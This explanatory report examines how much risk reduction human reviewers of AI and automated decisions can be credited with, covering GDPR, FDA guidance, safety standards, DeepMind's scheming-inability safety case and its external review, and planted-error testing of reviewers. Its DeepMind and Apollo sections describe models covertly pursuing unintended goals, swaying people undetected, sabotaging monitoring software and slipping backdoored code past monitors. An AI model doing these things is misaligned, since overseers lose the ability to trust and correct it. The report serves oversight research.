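### Decisions made solely by software

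Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. Companies can make such decisions if a contract requires it, the law allows it or the person explicitly consents. In most of these cases, they must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

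A company can avoid these limits by involving someone in the decision, but European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that the involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities also expect companies to record how far people are involved, and at what stage, in their data protection impact assessments.

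Courts have considered how much people actually contribute to a decision, whatever their formal role. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a credit score that the German agency SCHUFA had calculated and a bank had used to refuse a loan. It held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In the same year, an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what the staff knew or how they had checked.

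Of the laws discussed here, Article 22 therefore comes closest to requiring evidence that a review is real. But a real review is not necessarily effective. Suppose bank staff reverse two of every 100 refusals that software proposes. If only two were wrong, the staff may have caught every error. If 20 were wrong, they caught at most 10% of the errors, which gives a risk reduction factor of about 1.1. The review is real in both cases, because the staff can and do change decisions.

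Article 22 also has purposes that a catch rate doesn't measure. A rejected borrower may want to explain their circumstances to somebody who can respond, whether or not this reduces the bank's error rate. It would be a mistake to read the article as an unquantified safety rule, or to treat compliance with it as proof that a deployer's staff catch errors.

### Clinical software that a professional can check

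American law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device if health professionals can check its reasoning. Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains it in guidance that it revised in January 2026. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces.
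- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports health professionals' decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets those professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

These conditions resemble what an engineer would ask of a reviewer. The law exempts software for professionals but not equivalent software for patients, who often lack the knowledge to spot bad advice. The FDA also excludes software for time-critical decisions from this exemption, because a doctor in an emergency is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. FDA guidance recommends that the software explain in plain language how it works, what data its makers used and how they validated it.

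However, the exemption depends on what the developer intends the professional to be able to do, and the developer does not have to show what share of wrong recommendations professionals reject. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' experiment could check the model's sources, much as the law describes, but they often abandoned a correct answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

The latest revision of the FDA's guidance relies a little more on professionals. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, partly out of concern about automation bias. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Giving a single recommendation is sensible in that case, but a doctor with no alternatives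 to compare may find it harder to notice when the software has wrongly excluded other suitable treatments.

The FDA exemption benefits developers far more than the credit for a plant operator does, because software that meets the four conditions faces no device requirements, while the operator credit only lowers the standard for the shut-off. The closest automotive equivalent to the exemption is class C0, which removes the ASIL and also has no percentage attached.

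### Standards for AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a reference for engineers who want to use AI in safety functions, sorts uses of AI by the role AI plays. The most sensitive category covers AI that can make decisions automatically within a safety function. A separate category covers AI within a safety function that can't make such decisions, for example because it only helps with diagnosis. Other categories cover AI that engineers use only during development and AI that can affect safety only indirectly.

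Changing an AI system from a decision-maker into an adviser can therefore move it to a less sensitive category. The categories reflect what the software can do and don't measure how well a person responds to its advice. TR 5469 also distinguishes AI that engineers can assure with existing safety standards, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. A large language model would probably fall into the last group, and having a person read its output would not supply the missing methods.

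TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance without setting requirements. ISO and IEC have been drafting a follow-up technical specification, TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. Its requirements would give assessors a firmer basis for checking claims.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) is a consultancy report commissioned by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, not the regulator's policy. Adelard argues that automatic safeguards are difficult because, if conventional software could tell whether an AI system's output was correct, the plant would probably use it instead of the AI. Without such software, a plant that detects a problem will usually have to hand control to a person.

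Adelard also warns that human reviewers have difficulty recognising wrong but highly plausible outputs, and that current AI cannot meaningfully explain why it produced a particular result. As a system becomes more autonomous, human oversight may shrink to reading logs and making periodic checks. Adelard thinks the most realistic approach for a nuclear plant is to have a person mediate the AI's key decisions, though this may not suit rapid decisions or large volumes of data. It expects that AI will not be an option for some highly critical uses.

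Adelard breaks the overseer's work into steps: suspecting a problem, reporting it, confirming an error, explaining it, stopping further harm and correcting the cause. An engineer can use these steps to find what the overseer lacks, such as a log to confirm a suspected wrong reading. Adelard recommends logs, a way to question results and a way to return to a trusted state. It does not propose a reliability figure for operators, and it calls for more research into what they need to detect AI errors.

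Some of its suggestions reduce the need for a person to recognise errors. Engineers can limit an AI controller to a range in which every possible output is safe. For example, a valve that physically cannot open too far protects the plant even when nobody is watching. Engineers can also test a proposed plan on a simulated plant before using it. Output limits are practical only for simple outputs, and a company would still have to justify using AI instead of a conventional controller.

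### Oversight in the code for general-purpose models

The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, whose providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show how they comply. The European Parliament notes that following the code does not give providers the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would, and that the Commission had not requested such a standard for these models by October 2026.

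The code's commitment on risk oversight concerns the provider's own management, not human review of a model's answers before users act on them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must allocate four responsibilities for severe, large-scale risks: overseeing how the company manages them, owning them, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that the risk management is sound. Providers must also supply the staff, money, information and computing power for this work, and promote a healthy risk culture.

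Elsewhere, the code requires providers to assess the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The level of human oversight can affect such risks, so a provider should consider how much freedom customers will give the model. The code also requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about how well safeguards work. A provider that relied on human reviewers would have to apply that margin to them too, but the code does not specify how much risk reduction the provider could claim for them.

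However, the management duties could support a credit for the provider's own staff, such as those who investigate suspicious accounts. Somebody would be responsible for giving them enough time and information, and somebody else for checking that they do the work.

### DeepMind's safety case and its reviewers

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's internal use of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They considered scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Their argument has two premises:

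1. To cause severe harm in this way, the model would need both basic situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and where it is running) and the stealth of a highly skilled human.
2. Tests show that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals, so DeepMind does not need to prove that those goals are good.

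Human oversight supports the first premise. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under comparable oversight would need similar skill to do either. DeepMind credits oversight when it sets the threshold for how stealthy a model must be to count as dangerous. If staff watch the model less closely than DeepMind assumed, a moderately stealthy model might cause severe harm, and a test showing that it is less stealthy than the best humans would no longer be reassuring.

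Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, attacked this premise in the second of three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not establish its conclusion. Six reviewers each worked on the project for about a day a week over three months. They raised five objections to the reliance on oversight:

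- **It is unspecified.** DeepMind did not state who reviews what, who can approve or stop an action, how quickly they can intervene, or how many copies of the model run at once.
- **The human comparison lacks evidence.** DeepMind described its support as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short argument by analogy.
- **AI differs from employees.** It can work faster and produce more than people can read, and many copies of one model can make the same mistake.
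- **Companies have reasons to relax oversight.** Review costs time, and staff grow more trusting.
- **Reviewers make predictable mistakes.** They defer to automation, tire of alerts and can be swayed by the model.

DeepMind's own tests support the last objection. In one, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected. If each of those cases counts as a miss, the people's risk reduction factor was between 1.8 and 2.9. This estimate is rough, since the reviewers think the result also depends on how persuasive the model is and how rushed the people are.

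The reviewers added that oversight can become circular. If AI helps to write the monitoring and logging software that staff use to watch later models, a fault or sabotage in that software could stop them from seeing what those models do. An alarm that relies on the failed level gauge has the same weakness.

Their historical examples are less decisive. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both show that one accepted change can do great damage without stealth. But the reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths, among other thresholds, and Knight Capital's loss was below the financial threshold. Google DeepMind has elsewhere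 described severe harm as enough to "significantly harm humanity", a standard neither accident clearly meets.

Also, nobody in the two accidents was trying to cause harm. The reviewers' third example, Société Générale, is closer to scheming, because a trader at the French bank deliberately hid unauthorised positions that cost it €4.9 billion in 2008. Whether this refutes DeepMind depends on how skilled the trader's concealment was. The bank's staff received dozens of alerts but didn't follow them up properly, which suggests that ordinary oversight can fail even when the stealth is not exceptional.

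DeepMind's safety case already contained part of its reply. Phuong and colleagues had listed many of the same weaknesses, including that companies might trust AI more than people and oversee it less, but they expected the argument to hold in the near future. Phuong clarified the main claim before the review began, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers agreed that the weaknesses were real but did not think listing them was enough. They wanted an estimate of the remaining risk and a reason to accept it.

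The reviewers may have applied a stricter standard than DeepMind intended. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as exploratory research, and they judged it as a deployment decision. They also had little contact with DeepMind, which may hold unpublished details of its oversight. Their criticism is therefore strongest as a judgment of the published argument.

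Barrett and colleagues also used the three automotive ratings to judge how rigorous the safety case should be. They considered the possible harm severe, the exposure potentially high if Google used the model across its products, and the controllability uncertain. They did not assign an ASIL, but the highest severity and exposure ratings combined with controllability class C3 would give ASIL D. They recommended that a developer that wants to rely on oversight give reviewers representative logs, examples of failures and near misses, and evidence that staff actually applied the controls.

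### The same questions a plant operator faces

A plant operator's credit depends on a particular alarm, enough time, independence from the original failure, regular practice and audits. Even then, it normally stops at a factor of ten. The rules and arguments for AI cover some of these conditions:

| Where people are counted on | What their role changes | Time to act | Independent judgement | Evidence of performance |
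|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant operator answering an alarm | The shut-off may miss up to ten times as many demands | Must be sufficient | Required | Expert judgement under strict conditions, or calculation or site data |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | No high-risk duties | Not specified | Two of the four conditions require a person to finish first | Provider's own assessment of the AI's task |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No reduction, since oversight is an extra duty | Overseer must be able to intervene | Overseer must be able to stay aware of automation bias | No set catch rate |
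| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on solely automated decisions no longer apply | Not specified | Person must be able to change the decision | Company may have to prove a real role |
| FDA guidance | No medical device requirements | Time-critical uses excluded | Professional must be able to review the basis | No set catch rate |
| DeepMind safety case | A model must be stealthier to count as dangerous | Not specified | Assumed | Analogy with employees |

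The largest reductions do not require the strongest evidence. Article 6(3) and the FDA's exemption each remove a whole set of duties, while a plant operator who meets every condition normally lowers a requirement by one level. The comparison is not entirely fair, because lawmakers reserve these exemptions for uses they already consider less dangerous, and a small developer might be unable to afford a trial with doctors. But an exemption is the same whether professionals catch 20% of errors or 95%, so it gives the developer no reason to measure the rate.

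Process engineers also check operators' training and drill records periodically. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that developers state how long a safety case remains valid and what would trigger a reassessment, such as a new model version or a wider deployment. A company that relies on human reviewers could retest them whenever one of those triggers occurs.

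## What evidence would earn a reviewer a credit

A company that wants credit for its reviewers can measure how many errors they catch, as airports have done with security staff for more than 20 years. Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for bombs and weapons that almost never appear. Software regularly adds fictional weapons to the images, and at one European airport screeners caught 88% of them. That catch rate gives a risk reduction factor of 8.3, close to the factor of ten that process engineers usually credit to a plant operator, even though people tend to miss rare targets.

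The best argument for crediting people who review AI is that much of the discouraging evidence on approval prompts comes from reviews that nobody had designed for catching errors. Screeners, by contrast, train on a defined set of threats, look at the screen for about 20 minutes at a time and get feedback on their performance. Better conditions also help people who check agents. In one case, a clearer prompt raised volunteers' factor from 1.8 to 4.1. A reviewer can also know things that the model doesn't, such as that a supplier went out of business last month.

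Refusing all credit would also give companies less reason to train or test reviewers, because improving reviewers would never allow a company to relax any other requirement. Credit for measured performance gives companies that reason, but it also tempts them to exaggerate, so a claim has to be specific enough for an outsider to check.

### How to write the claim

Suppose that an agent proposes payments to a company's suppliers. Software compares each proposal with the company's records, and a clerk then approves or holds it. The claim could look like this, with invented results:

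| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Role | Accounts clerks who have completed the company's training |
| Task | Approve or hold each payment the agent proposes to an existing supplier |
| Kind of error | Wrong amount, wrong bank account or duplicate invoice that the software let through |
| Information shown | Invoice, purchase order and supplier's record, next to the agent's proposal |
| Workload | At most 50 payments a day for each clerk |
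| Result | Clerks caught 98 of 103 planted errors, which supports a miss rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence |
| Retest | After six months, or sooner if the model, the screen or the workload changes |

The kind and severity of the errors both matter. An average catch rate can hide a kind of error that a reviewer misses entirely. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for AI systems to find. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which also tested AI systems on planted errors, reports that detection usually rose as the errors went from subtle to blatant. A company could therefore get almost any catch rate it wanted by choosing which errors to plant.

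The claim should state the workload because attention fades quickly. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of screeners in which the catch rate began to fall after ten minutes under a high workload and fell faster as the shift went on.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, already recommends several of these items. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests that institutions track reviewers' error detection rate, limit their workload in each shift and reassess the oversight whenever the system changes. It also warns that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be in use until its makers have fixed it. By that principle, a credit for good reviewers would not excuse a bad model.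 The checklist is a self-assessment tool and does not set a required error detection rate.

### Planting errors

Airports test baggage screeners with threat image projection, software that adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, learns at once whether the software added the item and, if it did, checks the bag's image again without it. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), EU rules require screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum catch rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to the job.

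Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners had seen over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. Reliability, in this sense, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum. For decisions that affect someone's job, testing experts recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. If a test has reliability *r*₁, one that is *k* times as long has

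*r*₂ = *k* × *r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*₁)

By this formula, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 images and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. At the airport in the study, where 2.9% of bags contained a planted item, a screener would have to check about 3,400 bags to see 100 planted items.

Buser and colleagues also tested whether screeners' performance on planted images predicts how well they catch real items. The airport had sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags, and screeners who did better on the planted images were more likely to catch them. An earlier study found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another. A correlation shows only that the same people do well on both tests, so screeners might still catch 88% of planted images of weapons and a much smaller share of real weapons.

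One reason for a gap is that planted threats can look false. In the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated a sample of planted images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario. A bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse where nobody would hide it. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), by the same researchers, measured the effect by having 83 screeners search such images. Items that lined up badly with the rest of the bag were easier to spot. The researchers estimate that without these items the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%, which lowers the factor from 8.5 to 7.8.

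Planted errors can also make people better at the job. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment with 32 students, adding extra trials that always contained a target raised the catch rate on the ordinary trials from 68.0% to 75.6%, without more false alarms. The students' checking therefore cut missed targets by a factor of 4.1 instead of 3.1. Further tests suggested that the students improved because targets seemed more common, and not simply because they received feedback. But when every planted target was the same letter, students got no better at finding the other target letter. So a company that plants only duplicate invoices should not expect its clerks to notice more wrong bank accounts.

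Someone also has to check the measurements. GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reported in 2016 that some American airports had gone years without submitting their results on planted images. The agency in charge of airport security had also found that the pass rates from one of its undercover testing programmes were unreliable.

### Who does this for AI review

Apollo Research has planted failures in real records of agents' work to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic monitors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), states that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Anthropic's experiment with approval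 prompts planted errors, but it measured hired testers, not staff doing their own jobs.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, across all of their agents' activity and report the share that gets past both the monitors and the staff. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records a week, and people read about 50 of them. Planting flaws only among those 50 would show how skilled the reviewers are but would not count the flaws that never reach a person. A credit for the whole arrangement has to include those flaws.

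Such tests have precedents outside airports. American clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose results the testers know but the laboratory does not, or face sanctions. Some regulators have begun to suggest similar tests for AI. The EDPS checklist includes regularly planting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond. *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option. Pistillo and colleagues caution that planted tests probably overstate real performance, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

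### Changes that might raise the catch rate

If reviewers do badly, a company can change how they work, but researchers have tested many of the likely improvements only on older decision aids or simple visual searches.

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI system's recommendation if they had to decide for themselves before seeing it. That research used older decision aids, and the evidence for language models is less direct. The dermatologists described earlier wrote down an answer first, but that experiment had no group that skipped this step, so it cannot show whether deciding first helped.

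**Making checks easy.** Explanations can make people rely more on wrong advice, but Liu and Gao cite evidence, again from older aids, that explanations reduce this reliance when checking the advice is easy compared with doing the task alone. More direct support comes from the volunteers who judged an agent's requests. They caught more when the prompt supplied the facts they needed for checking.

Liu and Gao's own experiment used language models as reviewers. The models looked for security flaws in computer code using notes from an analysis tool, some of which falsely stated that a safety check was present. These false notes cut detection by up to 19 percentage points, and telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. When a separate step checked each note against the code and showed which ones were wrong, one model's accuracy rose by 12 points. A second model gained about half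 as much, which could be chance. Human reviewers may react differently, but a company could try having software test each of an agent's factual statements and show the clerk the ones that fail.

**Accountability.** Becker and colleagues mention a study in which filming people as they searched made them find more targets overall, but they still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare than when they were common. Accountability also includes penalties, but the threat of fines did not stop some lawyers from filing invented citations.

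**Fewer and larger decisions.** Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual permission requests, but nobody knows how many of the rejected plans were dangerous. Filtering out harmless prompts did not help participants in Yan's experiment.

Changing the question might help more. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment that asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present. People then no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones. At an airport, this would mean treating every bag as suspect, and when other researchers added a second question, whether the chosen item really was a target, people again missed more of the rare ones. The method may be more practical for payments, though this is untested. A clerk could pick the most suspicious payment in each day's batch and phone the supplier about it,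 so that the call replaces the second question.

**A second reviewer.** Studies of visual search disagree about whether adding a second person reduces the number of targets missed because they are rare. The EDPS checklist recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with serious consequences for individuals. A second clerk who can see that the first has approved a payment is not checking it independently.

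### Reviewing an agent's payments

Suppose that the agent in the earlier example proposes 12,000 payments a year, about 48 each working day, and that 60 are wrong in one of the ways the claim covers. The software stops 50 of them, which reduces the number of wrong payments by a factor of six, and the other ten reach the clerks. The company will accept one wrong payment a year, so the clerks must stop nine of the ten, a further reduction by a factor of ten.

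By the arithmetic used for driver tests, 29 planted errors without a miss would support that factor with 95% confidence. The trouble is that good clerks would often fail. A team that misses only 2% of errors has a 56% chance of catching all 29. A larger test can allow some misses:

| Misses allowed | Planted errors needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |
| 5 | 103 |

The same team would pass the 103-error test 98% of the time. If the company plants errors in 3% of payments, roughly the airport's rate, the test takes about three and a half months. The result applies to the team as a whole, so making the claim for each clerk separately would require 103 planted errors per clerk.

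The planted errors should resemble the agent's own mistakes, especially those that got past the software. The software already stops errors made by changing digits at random, so the clerks' results on those would not be a good measure of how well they catch the ten that reach them. The payment system has to block every planted payment, even if a clerk approves it. The company also needs to record how many correct payments the clerks hold, since a clerk who held everything would pass the test while holding up every legitimate payment.

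The credit depends on the upper limit of the miss rate, so missing the target reduces it sharply:

| Errors missed, out of 103 | Factor observed | Factor supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 35 |
| 5 | 21 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A team of clerks that misses ten errors appears to have met the target, but the company can claim only a factor of 6.3 for the team. To keep to one wrong payment a year, the company would have to improve the software's factor from 6 to 9.5. If the clerks miss 20, the software would need a factor of 16. Better software would also change which errors reach the clerks, so the clerks would need a new test.

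The company could add a second clerk instead. If each clerk misses 16% of errors and the analyst assumes high dependence between them, the nuclear industry's formula gives the pair a risk reduction factor of about 11. The company should test the pair together on the same kind of planted errors before claiming that figure.

After the test, the company has to keep planting errors. Without them, the clerks would see a wrong payment only about once every five weeks, and the measured catch rate would no longer describe their work. The company should also compare that rate with the real errors found later, for instance when suppliers complain. If the claim is right, one wrong payment a year should get through on average. Four or more in a year would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, and would suggest that the planted errors were too easy to catch.

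Even a successful test does not cover every risk. The clerk cannot recognise a fraudulent invoice that agrees with every record the clerk can see, so the claim includes no credit for catching one. If the bank can still reverse a payment, a later check may be cheaper than a stricter clerk.

### Why one test cannot cover a whole model

The developer of a general-purpose model could not run this exercise once and claim the result for every use. If it tested 50 tasks, four kinds of error and three groups of readers, it would have 600 combinations. At 29 planted errors each, the readers would have to catch all 17,400. The list would still leave out most of what people ask the model.

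Pooling the combinations would save effort only if a result on one task predicted results on others. The students who improved on one letter but not the other, and the contradictory studies that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed, are reasons not to assume this. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, accordingly calls for a separate test of human oversight in each high-risk application.

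Planting errors also requires a known right answer and a safe way to undo the error. The payment system can block a false payment, and the X-ray machine can show the bag again without the bomb. A chatbot provider that planted a wrong dose in a parent's conversation could not be sure the correction would arrive before the parent gave the medicine.
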